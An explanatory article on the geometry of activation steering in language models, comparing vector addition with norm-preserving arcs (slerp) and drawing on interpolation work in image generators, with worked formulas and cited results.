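# How the path and norm of activation steering shape a model's behavior

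## What activation steering is, and why the length of a hidden state matters

Activation steering controls a language model by changing its internal state while it produces text, without changing its weights or the prompt. This usually means adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to another list of numbers partway through the model's computation. The steering vector represents a concept or behavior, such as joy, flattery, refusal or talk of weddings. Adding more of it generally strengthens the effect, until the text stops making sense.

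Adding a growing multiple of one vector moves the internal state along a straight line. Researchers working on image generators found that points on a straight line between two internal states produced poor images, while points on an arc produced good ones. Some steering methods for language models now rotate the state instead of adding a vector to it. Whether this helps depends on what the internal state is and how its length affects the model.

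### The residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A vector is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every vector based on the tokens before it. A hidden state, or activation, is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta that much steering research uses, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 entries.

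Most current language models are transformers, and a layer of a transformer adds to the hidden state where one might expect it to write a new one. It does so twice. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then works on each token by itself. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write this out for a hidden state h as, in slightly simplified notation:

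h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

The result h″ goes on to the next layer. This running sum is called the residual stream. Each step takes as input a copy of the stream normalized to a standard length, but adds its output to the unnormalized original. Anything added to the stream at layer 10 is therefore still in the sum at layer 30, unless a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the final token's hidden state once more and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score yᵢ. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by giving token i the probability e^(yᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(yⱼ) over all tokens j. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

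The normalizing step in most recent models is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper form of an older step called LayerNorm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the model families that use it. For a hidden state x with n entries,

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

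Here g is a list of n weights that the model learns in training, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The length of a vector, its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖x‖. RMS(x) is therefore ‖x‖ divided by √n, and dividing x by it keeps the vector's direction but sets its norm to √n, which is 64 for Llama 2 7B. If every entry of the hidden state doubles, RMS(x) doubles too, so the layer receives the same input. LayerNorm, which older models such as GPT-2 use, also subtracts the average of the entries first. Zhang and Sennrich note that LayerNorm and RMS normalization are equivalent when that average is zero.

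The length of a hidden state matters because an addition of a given size changes the direction of a short hidden state a lot and that of a long one hardly at all. This is true whether the addition comes from the model's own layers or from an engineer. No layer receives the length as input, but each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where the hidden state still has its length.

### From two averages to a steering vector

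Suppose the aim is to make a model sound joyful. One collects passages that express joy and passages that do not, runs them all through the model, and records the hidden states at one chosen layer. Call the average over the joyful passages μ₊ and the average over the others μ₋. The steering vector is the difference of these means:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Whatever the two sets of passages have in common cancels in the subtraction. Steering then consists of one operation at the chosen layer, while the model runs on some new prompt:

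h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A larger α pushes harder toward joy, and a negative one pushes away from it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues did this for joy and eleven other concepts. They instructed Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to write 500 passages showing the concept. In one version of the experiment, the contrast set was 500 passages that the model under study wrote from an empty prompt. With α at 200, far above the useful range, the most probable next tokens for joy included "feeling", "happiness", "ecstatic", "joyful" and "laughter", which suggests that the vector points in the intended direction. Within the useful range, steering makes such words more likely, but the prompt still affects what comes next.

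The subtraction does not remove accidental differences. If the joyful passages are mostly about holidays, the vector will represent holidays as well as joy. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this with sets of examples in which about 90% came from a single cluster of topics. A steering vector made from plain averages pointed largely along the topic direction (the cosine of the angle between them was 0.85, where 1 would mean the same direction), and its benchmark score fell by 46%. So when steering works badly, the problem may be v itself, which changing the length or path would not fix.

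Activation steering has roots in image generation, where by 2016 researchers were adding a "smile" direction to the internal state behind a picture of a face. In language models, Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors in 2022 by numerical optimization, which had to be repeated for every vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which avoids this search by subtracting the hidden states for one short prompt, such as "Hate", from those for another, such as "Love". When the researchers added the difference to a model's hidden states as it completed "I hate you because", the model continued with a declaration of love.

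A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters attached, one showing the behavior and the other its opposite. They took the difference in hidden states at the answer letter, averaged it over all the pairs, and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, points out that averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the averages. In Llama 2 13B Chat, a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of the answer showing corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, from 0.57 to 0.83, and a multiplier of −1 lowered it to 0.45. On the same kind of test for sycophancy,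 the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the probability fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, when steering was meant to raise it.

People use steering partly because it takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Applications include controlling the tone and topic of text, toxicity, truthfulness and the refusal of harmful requests. Researchers also use steering to test whether a direction in the hidden states influences what a model does. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked the model to choose between pairs of activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector on the description of an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess,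 and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

### Why a given α means little by itself

Published values of the steering multiplier α vary widely. Panickssery and colleagues used 1 and 2, Turner and colleagues report that theirs are typically below 15, Taimeskhanov and colleagues went up to 200, and the emotion experiment used 0.5. These values alone don't show who steered hardest, because the vector added to the residual stream is αv. The same α does more when the steering vector v is longer, and the length of v depends on the passages, model and layer used to compute it. Some researchers first scale v to length one, which changes the meaning of α again.

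The hidden state that the vector is added to varies just as much in length. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019, its norm grows by about 4.5% a layer on average, or roughly eightfold over the whole model. A vector half as long as the hidden state at the first layer would be only about a sixteenth as long as the one at the last.

The norm probably grows because each layer receives only a normalized copy of the stream, which makes it hard to subtract the right amount to erase old information. Writing new information at a slightly larger scale is easier. In GPT-2 XL, the weights that control the attention output grow with depth at about the same rate as the output itself, which fits this explanation. Norms grow similarly in many other models, although in some Pythia and GPT-Neo models they fall again in later layers. Norms also differ between tokens at the same layer. In GPT-2 XL,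 the token that marks the start of a text is the extreme case, with a norm far above its neighbors' at most layers. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), a study of seven models, reports that norms at most layers are much more spread out in Gemma models than in Llama and Qwen models.

A better measure is relative strength, the norm of the added vector divided by the norm of the hidden state it joins:

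relative strength = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

An added vector of norm 20 has a relative strength of 0.4 where the hidden state has norm 50, and 0.05 where it has norm 400. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses this measure because hidden-state norms grow with model size, so raw strengths can't be compared between small and large models. It scales the steering vector to length one and sets α to a chosen fraction of the hidden state's norm.

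Papers define relative strength differently. Xenos and colleagues scale the addition to the norm of each token's own hidden state, so every token gets the same relative strength. Sofroniew and colleagues scale it to the average norm at the layer over a large body of text. Their strength of 0.5 therefore adds a vector half as long as a typical hidden state, which is a smaller relative change for a token whose hidden state is unusually long. The choice probably matters little for Llama and Qwen models, whose norms at middle and later layers fall in a fairly narrow range, but it could matter a good deal for Gemma.

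### Perplexity, probes and judges

Perplexity, one of a handful of measurements used to support claims about steering, is a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the model's average surprise per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Turner and colleagues used 300,000 web documents, half of them about weddings, and found that a wedding vector lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity on sentences about weddings and left it about the same on the rest. This is the desired result, since a rise in perplexity on unrelated text would mean that steering had damaged the model's general ability to predict.

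A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state to guess whether a concept is present. Probes can help test whether that information lies in the hidden state's direction or in its length, also called its norm. The seven-model study trained probes on raw hidden states, on hidden states scaled to length one, and on the norm alone. Removing the length barely reduced accuracy, and the norm alone did little better than guessing, so for the concepts tested, the information lies in the direction. But a probe cannot show that the model uses this information, which is a reason to steer as well. Sofroniew and colleagues did both for 35 emotions. The better an emotion's probe readings tracked the model's preferences, the more steering with that emotion shifted those preferences, with a correlation of 0.85.

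Neither measurement covers the quality of the steered text, so researchers usually have a second language model rate it. Xenos and colleagues had their judge give separate scores from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one score is low, so a joyful reply that ignores the question scores badly. A model's ratings can be biased in odd ways, but 23 human raters, working through 296 of the texts, ranked the steering methods in the same order.

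### Direction, norm and path

Adding αv to a hidden state generally turns the state toward v and changes its length. When a steered model behaves well or badly, the cause could be the change in direction, the change in length, or how the steering strength was increased.

RMSNorm removes the hidden state's length, so the next layer receives only its final direction. If two methods leave the state pointing the same way, their effects can differ only through its length.

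The hidden state's norm after steering affects behavior more indirectly. It determines how much later layers can change the state's direction by adding to it, and so how much of the steering remains after the last layer. An unusual norm may also make the state off-distribution, meaning unlike the states the model produces without intervention.

The steering path is the set of hidden states produced as the amount of steering rises from none to full. On any single run, the model computes from only one of these states, so a straight line and an arc that end at the same hidden state give identical next-token probabilities at full steering. The path can matter only at intermediate settings, where the line and the arc give different hidden states for the same nominal amount of steering.

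## What interpolation in image generators showed

The idea of steering along an arc comes from image generators. These turn a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture, and different latent vectors give different pictures. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes pictures while a second learns to tell them from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses a picture into a latent vector and a decoder that turns the vector back into a picture. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from a latent vector of pure noise and remove the noise in many small steps.

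Interpolation makes a picture halfway between two others by giving the generator a latent vector that lies between theirs. A straight line is the obvious path, but between two long random vectors it passes through vectors that are much too short.

### Why long random vectors have nearly the same norm

Most generators draw each entry of the latent vector independently from a standard normal, or Gaussian, distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For a vector z with d entries, the squared norm is

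‖z‖² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²

Each squared entry has mean 1 and variance 2, so their sum, the squared norm, has mean d and variance 2d. Near d, taking the square root shrinks differences by a factor of 2√d. The norm is therefore close to √d, with a standard deviation of about √(2d) / (2√d) = 1/√2, or 0.71.

This spread stays the same however many entries the vector has. With 100 entries, the norm is about 10, give or take 0.7. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, point out that Stable Diffusion's latent vectors have 16,384 entries and so a norm of about 128. The spread is still 0.7, so nearly all the norms fall between 126 and 130. The vectors therefore lie in a thin shell, which Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2018), in *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models*, compare to a soap bubble. They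 also show that the effect does not depend on the bell curve. If d entries are drawn evenly from between −1 and 1, the norm is close to √(d/3), with an even smaller spread.

Practically no sample lands near the origin, even though the Gaussian density is highest there, because in many dimensions there is far less space near the origin than at a distance of √d.

Two independent samples are also nearly at right angles to each other. Their dot product is a sum of d terms that are as often negative as positive, so they mostly cancel. The cosine of the angle between the samples averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.1 for 100 entries and less than 0.01 for Stable Diffusion.

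### The dip in the middle of a straight line

Linear interpolation between latent vectors a and b takes the points (1 − t)a + tb, with t running from 0 to 1. If both vectors have norm √d and stand at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖(1 − t)a + tb‖ = √d · √((1 − t)² + t²)

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, calculated how the norm changes along a straight line between two random latent vectors in 100 dimensions. It starts at 10, falls to 10 × √½ ≈ 7.1 at the midpoint and climbs back to 10. The shortfall of 2.9 is about four standard deviations, so vectors this short almost never appeared in the generator's training. With more dimensions, the shortfall grows in proportion to √d while the standard deviation stays about the same. In Stable Diffusion, the midpoint norm is about 90.5, which is 53 standard deviations too short.

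White showed pictures from DCGAN, an early GAN, along a straight line and an arc between the same two endpoints. The straight line gave weak images near the middle, and the arc did not. White compared the images only by eye, but researchers saw the same problem in diffusion models. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) got blurry pictures from the straight line in *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models*. Landolsi and Kahl (2025) describe washed-out images that lack detail in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*.

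### How slerp keeps the norm

White's remedy was spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which Ken Shoemake had introduced in 1985 for animating rotations. With θ as the angle between a and b,

slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] · a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] · b

To see that this keeps the norm, suppose that a and b both have norm 1. Subtract from b the part that lies along a, and scale the rest to norm 1:

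e = (b − cos θ · a) / sin θ

The vector e is at right angles to a, and b equals cos θ · a + sin θ · e. Substituting this for b in the slerp formula, and using the identity sin((1 − t)θ) = sin θ cos(tθ) − cos θ sin(tθ), leaves

slerp(a, b; t) = cos(tθ) · a + sin(tθ) · e

The squared norm is cos²(tθ) + sin²(tθ), which is 1 for every t. If a and b both have norm R, the interpolated vector also has norm R. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) uses this proof and adds that the angle from a is tθ, so the vector turns at a constant rate. *Local Consistency and Higher-Order Structure of Spherical Interpolation* (2026) describes slerp as following the shorter geodesic on the sphere. The only exception is when the vectors are exactly opposite, because no single shortest arc connects them.

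In White's example, slerp gives each vector a weight of 0.71 at the midpoint, while the straight line gives each a weight of 0.5. The two midpoints point in the same direction and differ only in norm. When the endpoints have equal norms, the line and the arc pass through the same directions, because both lie in the plane that contains a and b. They turn at slightly different rates, so a quarter of the way between perpendicular vectors, the line has turned 18.4° and the arc 22.5°.

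So the bad pictures in the middle of the line come from the norm. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by rescaling the points on the line, which brought back the fine detail. Samuel and colleagues tested the norm without interpolation, by keeping the direction of a Stable Diffusion latent vector fixed and changing only its norm. The pictures got worse as the norm rose above or fell below 128.

Some generators are less sensitive. Leśniak and colleagues trained DCGAN on photographs of celebrities and found that it could make recognizable faces from vectors near the origin, though these were noisy and less varied. The ability appeared late in training, so they suggested that the poor images midway through interpolations in other work might come from stopping training early or from a weak architecture. Vectors with very large norms still gave unrealistic, oversaturated images. *Latent Diffusion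 Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) reports that its model produces natural images along a straight line between two noise vectors, while images from VAE-based models degrade.

### Why the right norm is not enough

Slerp keeps the norm constant only if both endpoints have the same norm. Landolsi and Kahl point out that the norm along the path can otherwise leave the range between the endpoint norms. For example, if the endpoints have norms of 12 and 8 and the angle between them is 120°, the norm first rises to about 12.4, then falls to about 7.8 and ends at 8. This doesn't happen at right angles, so the problem is small for two fresh noise samples, which are nearly perpendicular. It matters more for latent vectors found by inversion, which means running a generator backwards from an existing picture.

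One alternative is to rescale each point on the straight line to the weighted average of the two endpoint norms. This reproduces both endpoints exactly, and the norm never exceeds the larger of the two. Samuel and colleagues instead searched numerically for a path along which every vector has a likely norm.

Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, proposed a method they call LOL. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero is itself Gaussian, but its variance is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. Dividing by the square root of that sum restores the original distribution. For two vectors this gives

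[(1 − t)a + tb] / √((1 − t)² + t²)

which is the straight line with its norm corrected. Agustsson and colleagues had published this two-vector formula in 2017, and for perpendicular vectors of equal norm it follows the same arc as slerp at a slightly different pace.

Bodin and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 1,250 pairs of inverted photographs. Both photographs in a pair showed the same kind of object, so a good in-between picture should show it too. They measured how often a classifier recognized the object and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real pictures are more alike.

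| Method | Object recognized | FID | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.9% | 199 | 0.006 seconds |
| Slerp | 64.6% | 42.6 | 0.009 seconds |
| Numerical search (Samuel and colleagues) | 62.1% | 46.0 | 30 seconds |
| Rescaled line (LOL) | 67.4% | 38.9 | 0.006 seconds |

Correcting the norm accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the rescaled line does slightly better than slerp. The ranking of the other methods is less certain. Samuel and colleagues found that their own search did much better than slerp, with 51.6% of objects recognized against 30.4%, but Bodin and colleagues could not reproduce that lead with the same code.

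A latent vector can also have the right norm and still produce a failed image. A vector whose entries are all 1 has a norm of exactly √d, but it looks nothing like noise. Bodin and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 constant vectors scaled to the likeliest norm, and the images failed. Ordinary noise samples scaled to the same norm gave realistic images. A latent vector therefore needs a typical direction as well as a typical norm. Slerp between two independent Gaussian noise samples meets this condition because their mixture still looks like Gaussian noise.

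Inverted latent vectors often do not resemble noise. Some reproduced their photograph well but failed a statistical test of whether their entries followed the Gaussian distribution. Excluding the vectors that failed avoided many of the poor pictures that slerp otherwise produced, so interpolating along an arc does not make up for endpoints that fail the test.

Landolsi and Kahl found a related failure when averaging many latent vectors. They inverted up to 96 photographs of tree frogs, averaged the resulting vectors and rescaled the average to norm √d. This gave good pictures with a few photographs but degenerate ones with many, because inverted vectors share a small bias. Averaging N vectors shrinks their random parts by a factor of √N but leaves the bias unchanged. Rescaling then multiplies everything by about √N, so with 96 photographs the bias becomes nearly ten times as large. Treating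 the mean of each channel (one layer of the latent image) separately, so that rescaling does not amplify it, removed much of the damage.

### What diffusion models use now

Slerp is the standard way to interpolate between noise vectors in diffusion models, according to Bodin and colleagues. *Representation Learning via Composite Subspace Flow Matching* (2026) uses it on 128-dimensional latent vectors because a straight line between them would cross the empty interior of the shell they lie on. *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (2026) searches for better starting noise and puts each new candidate back on the sphere because generators are highly sensitive to the norm of the noise.

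Many recent image generators use flow matching, which trains a network to carry a noise vector to the latent vector of a picture, usually along a straight line. The route matters here in a way it doesn't for interpolation, because the network trains on the points along it. In *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) tested whether an arc would be better than a straight line.

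The first experiment tested where the content of a picture lies. A VAE represents a picture as a grid of vectors, and the experiment combined the directions of one picture's vectors with the norms of another's from the same class. The decoded result stayed close to the picture that supplied the directions. Replacing only the directions changed the picture almost as much as replacing the vectors entirely.

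They then trained the same network in four ways and measured the FID of its pictures:

- With ordinary latent vectors and straight lines, the FID was 26.35.
- With ordinary latent vectors and a path that turned along an arc while the norm changed evenly, it was 27.26.
- With all latent vectors fixed at norm √d and straight lines, it was 22.85.
- With all latent vectors fixed at norm √d and arcs, it was 20.55.

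Avoiding the dip in norm did not help by itself. Meral and colleagues think this is because the network still had to learn changes in norm that barely affect the picture. Giving every latent vector the same norm produced most of the improvement, even with straight lines. The arc added 2.3 points, but this version also used a different procedure for generating pictures, so the path may not account for all of that gain.

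### Straight steps that work

White's paper also used straight lines successfully. White made faces smile by adding multiples of the difference between the mean latent vectors of smiling and unsmiling faces. The main difficulty was that women smiled more often than men in the photographs, so removing a smile also made a face look more male until White balanced the two groups.

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, apply nearly the same method to the prompt of a modern image generator. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called a text embedding, which guides the generator. For a concept such as happiness, a language model writes pairs of prompts, such as one for a portrait of a sad person and one for a happy person. The method makes a steering vector of length one from the embeddings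 of the relevant words, then adds α times this vector to the embeddings of selected words in a new prompt, such as "man". This is activation addition applied to a text encoder, so the embedding moves along a straight line.

The result is a slider that gradually makes a person look older or a scene more crowded. A small α has no visible effect, and a large one starts to change other parts of the picture. The method therefore searches for a usable range by generating about 14 pictures at different values of α and measuring how much neighboring pictures differ. It adds or moves values where the picture changes too abruptly, and drops values whose pictures are too similar to the original or too different from it.

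Ekin and Gandelsman used a vision model to rate how much more clearly each edited picture showed the requested attribute. On the generator FLUX.dev, their straight-line method scored 0.38, compared with 0.15 for FluxSpace, which also needs no training, and 0.36 for Flux Slider, which trains a separate module for each concept. On the stronger Qwen-Image-Edit, the straight-line method scored 0.63, while two trained methods on a different generator scored 0.48 and 0.75. On a measure of smoothness, where lower is better, it scored 0.39 and 0.42, in the middle of the other methods' range of 0.33 to 0.50. FluxSpace was the smoothest, but it often made little visible change.

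The comparison shows that a straight line can give gradual control over a limited range without any correction to the norm. It doesn't include an arc through the same space, so it can't show that a straight line is better than an arc.

Text embeddings need not behave like Gaussian noise. The calculation that gives a norm of √d assumes independent random entries with mean zero. A text embedding is the output of a trained network, and its entries depend on each other and on the text, so the calculation doesn't predict its norm or the angle between two embeddings.

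The amount of norm lost along a straight line also depends on the size of the step. The midpoint between two vectors of equal norm at an angle θ has cos(θ/2) times their norm. This is a loss of 29% for two noise vectors at right angles but only 1.5% at an angle of 20°, so an edit that moves an embedding a short way stays close to the arc.

The generator also uses the noise and the text embeddings differently. It turns the noise into a picture, using the text embeddings as context along the way. The meaning of the text is spread over many tokens. When Ekin and Gandelsman steer the text embeddings, the noise keeps its usual norm.

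### The argument by analogy

Applied to language models, the case for steering along an arc has three premises:

1. The states that a model naturally produces have nearly equal norms.
2. The content of a state lies in its direction.
3. The model handles states of unusual norm badly.

Therefore, one should change the content of a state by moving it along an arc, which turns the state and keeps its norm.

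Gaussian latent vectors have nearly equal norms because of how the generator draws its noise. Norms that barely vary can carry very little information, so content lies almost entirely in direction. A model trained on these vectors is not trained on other norms, but it does not necessarily handle them poorly. The results from Stable Diffusion and DCGAN show that models differ in how well they handle unusual norms.

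The conclusion is also too specific, because the premises support only keeping the norm, and a straight line with its norm corrected does that as well as slerp.

None of the three premises is guaranteed to hold in a language model. Hidden states can have different norms, and in GPT-2 XL the norms grow with depth. Because of RMSNorm, an unusual norm may also do less harm than in an image generator. The premises therefore need testing. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* tests them by changing the angle and the norm of hidden states separately.

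## What adding a vector does to direction and norm

A single number, α, controls how much ordinary steering changes both the angle and the norm of a hidden state. Simple geometry gives the size of each change and shows that a straight line and an arc differ less than their shapes suggest.

### A hidden state in two parts

Let s be the steering vector scaled to length one, so that α is the norm of the added vector. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* splits a hidden state h of norm r into a part along s and a part at right angles to s. The concept score c, which is the cosine of the angle between h and s, determines the size of each part:

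h = rc · s + r√(1 − c²) · w

Here w is a vector of length one at right angles to s. The second part, the remainder, holds everything in the state that the steering vector does not represent, such as the prompt's topic and the grammar of the sentence so far.

Suppose that h has norm 100 and a concept score of 0.1. It then has 10 units along s and a remainder of 99.5, and it stands at an angle of 84.3° to the steering vector. Adding αs changes the first part and leaves the remainder alone:

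h + αs = (rc + α) · s + r√(1 − c²) · w

The two parts are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the new norm r′. Dividing the part along s by r′ gives the new concept score c′:

r′ = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

c′ = (rc + α) / r′

With α = 50, the component along s grows from 10 to 60, the norm rises to 116, and the concept score rises to 0.52. With α = 200, the norm is 232 and the concept score is 0.90.

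Only the starting score and the relative strength α/r affect the final score. A state of norm 1,000 would need an α of 500 to reach 0.52. The same α therefore moves tokens with different norms by different amounts. With α at 50 and a starting score of 0.1, a token with norm 50 ends at 0.74 and one with norm 200 at 0.33. Norms vary less than this while a model generates text. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, their standard deviation across generated tokens is about 12.5% of the mean. If the mean norm in this example were 100, most tokens would end between 0.48 and 0.56. Differences in the starting score widen the spread.

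The change in norm also depends on the state's score before steering. With r = 100 and α = 50, a state with a score of 0.5 grows to norm 132, while one with a score of −0.5 shrinks to 87 because the added vector cancels part of the state. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) objects to addition because it changes the norm by an amount that nobody chose and that differs from token to token. The paper's method turns the state toward the steering vector along an arc and keeps its norm.

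At low strength the objection matters little, because the norm barely changes. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, steered a Qwen model with α between 40 and 60, but the hidden states had a norm of about 430, so the relative strength was only 0.09 to 0.14. The paper attributes the large norm to compressing the model to four bits. In the running example, a relative strength of 0.14 turns the state by 7.8° and lengthens it by 2.4%. *ORBIT* (2026), which proposes a rotation method for several traits at once, treats addition as approximately a rotation by a small angle, so the choice between adding and rotating matters only when steering is strong.

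### Why equal steps turn the state less and less

Raising α in steps of 50 gives the following results for the same hidden state:

| α | Norm | Concept score | Angle to the steering vector | Turn in this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 | 84.3° | – |
| 50 | 116 | 0.52 | 58.9° | 25.4° |
| 100 | 148 | 0.74 | 42.1° | 16.8° |
| 150 | 188 | 0.85 | 31.9° | 10.3° |
| 200 | 232 | 0.90 | 25.4° | 6.5° |

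A small addition turns the state by an angle proportional to sin θ / r′, where θ is the current angle between the state and the steering vector s. Each step makes θ smaller and r′ larger, so the next step turns the state less and adds more to its norm. The fourth step, for example, adds 44 of its 50 units to the norm. But a state that starts with a negative concept score turns faster and faster until it is at right angles to s, then slows down.

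Solving the formula for α gives the strength needed to reach a chosen score γ:

α = r · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

A score of 0.7 requires an α of about 87.5 and leaves the state with norm 139. A score of 0.9 requires an α of 195. A score of 0.99 requires an α of 688, which makes the state seven times its original length, and no finite α gives a score of 1.

An arc reaches a concept score of 0.7 at a fixed norm of 100, so the remainder, which holds the model's information about the prompt, shrinks from 99.5 to 71.4. Addition leaves the remainder at 99.5 but raises the component along the steering vector to 97.5, compared with 70 for the arc. At any given concept score, the ratio of component to remainder is the same for both methods, so the next layer receives the same input once the state is normalized. In Llama 2 7B, where RMSNorm gives a norm of 64 before the learned weights apply,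 that input has 44.8 units along the steering vector and a remainder of 45.7, compared with 6.4 and 63.7 without steering.

### The line and the arc share their directions

The match at 0.7 is no coincidence. The great circle from h toward s consists of the states

r · (cos θ · s + sin θ · w)

with θ falling from the starting angle θ₀ to 0. The straight line consists of the states

(rc + α) · s + r√(1 − c²) · w

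with α rising from 0. Both are mixtures of the same two vectors, s and w, with a positive amount of w. The direction of such a mixture depends only on the ratio of the two amounts. On the arc the ratio is cos θ / sin θ, which starts at cos θ₀ / sin θ₀ and rises continuously without limit as θ approaches 0. On the line it is (rc + α) / (r√(1 − c²)). This starts at the same value, because c = cos θ₀, and also rises continuously without limit. Every direction on the arc therefore occurs on the line at exactly one value of α, and in the same order. The only exception is s itself, which the arc reaches and the line merely approaches.

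Blow (2002), in *Hacking Quaternions*, explained a version of this for video games, where programmers store a rotation as a vector of four numbers and interpolate between two such vectors. Blow mentions a colleague who had replaced every slerp (interpolation along the arc) in his animation software with straight-line interpolation. For steering, *A Geometric Account* notes that choosing α separately for each token to reach a target score, then restoring the original norm, is exactly the same as rotating along the arc.

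The line and the arc still differ in speed and in norm. Slerp covers the 84.3° in this example at a constant rate, 21.1° for each quarter of the way, while equal steps of α cover a smaller angle each time. This difference in speed is a matter of parameterization, and the formula above can be used to find the α values that give even steps of angle.

Steering along a straight line changes the norm in the opposite direction from image interpolation, where the vectors in the middle of the line are too short. A steering line starts at the hidden state's original norm and moves outward unless the initial concept score is negative, so the vectors become too long. Steering a hidden state to a score of 0.7 increases its norm by 39%.

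The shared directions also appear to be good. *A Geometric Account* tested this by holding the norm and concept score fixed while turning the remainder away from w, toward another direction at right angles to both s and w. Perplexity was almost always lowest with no turn, and it rose about equally on either side. Turning toward random directions did the least damage, while turning toward directions along which hidden states naturally vary a lot did the most, presumably because the model uses them. So two states with the same norm and concept score can still differ in quality, but this is no reason to prefer the arc to the line, because neither turns the remainder.

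### What the leftover norm can still do

If adding a vector and rotating the activation give the next layer the same input, the extra norm from the addition can affect the model only through the residual stream. The following account is inferred from the architecture, not from experiments.

Suppose two copies of a model have hidden states with the same directions at every token, but the states have norm 100 in one copy and 139 in the other. The next attention step computes the same output in both copies because it works from normalized states. If that output has norm 20 and is at right angles to the state, adding it turns the shorter state by 11.3° and the longer one by 8.2°. It would turn a state of norm 232 by only 4.9°. After this addition, the two copies' states point in different directions, so the copies compute different outputs from the next step on.

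A larger norm thus gives more weight to everything in the stream at the moment of steering, including the remainder as well as the concept. This makes it harder for later layers to undo the steering, but also harder for them to add what they compute from the prompt. For comparison, the norm of GPT-2 XL's hidden states normally takes seven or eight layers to grow by 39%.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues make a related split, dividing the score the model gives each token into two terms. The first comes from the added vector αv, which the residual stream carries to the output. The second covers everything else that steering changes, including how the later layers respond to αv.

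You et al. argue that changing the norm disrupts a design in which normalization keeps activation lengths stable and direction carries meaning. Changing the norm could only cause such a disruption through the weighting just described.

Even without steering, the size of a layer's output relative to the residual stream varies a good deal with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten math problems and divided the norm of each layer's output by the norm of the stream it was added to. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. They also measured whether each output pointed with or against the stream. In much of the first half, the outputs pointed against it, which suggests that those layers were erasing information. From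 the middle on, the layers mostly reinforced what was already there.

If steering works similarly, the effect of extra norm should depend on depth. A vector added early passes through many layers that make large updates and tend to erase what is already in the state, so a larger norm might help preserve it. A vector added late is less likely to be erased, and extra norm there would mainly dilute the small adjustments the last layers make to refine the choice of the next token. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping one of these late layers hardly affects the other layers' computations but affects the model's prediction as much as skipping an early one. *A Geometric Account* steered every model at 75% of its depth, so its experiments that vary the norm at a fixed angle do not test the early case.

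### What a steering path is

Each run normally uses only one point on the steering path, so researchers can see the path only by running the model at many steering strengths and plotting its behavior against strength.

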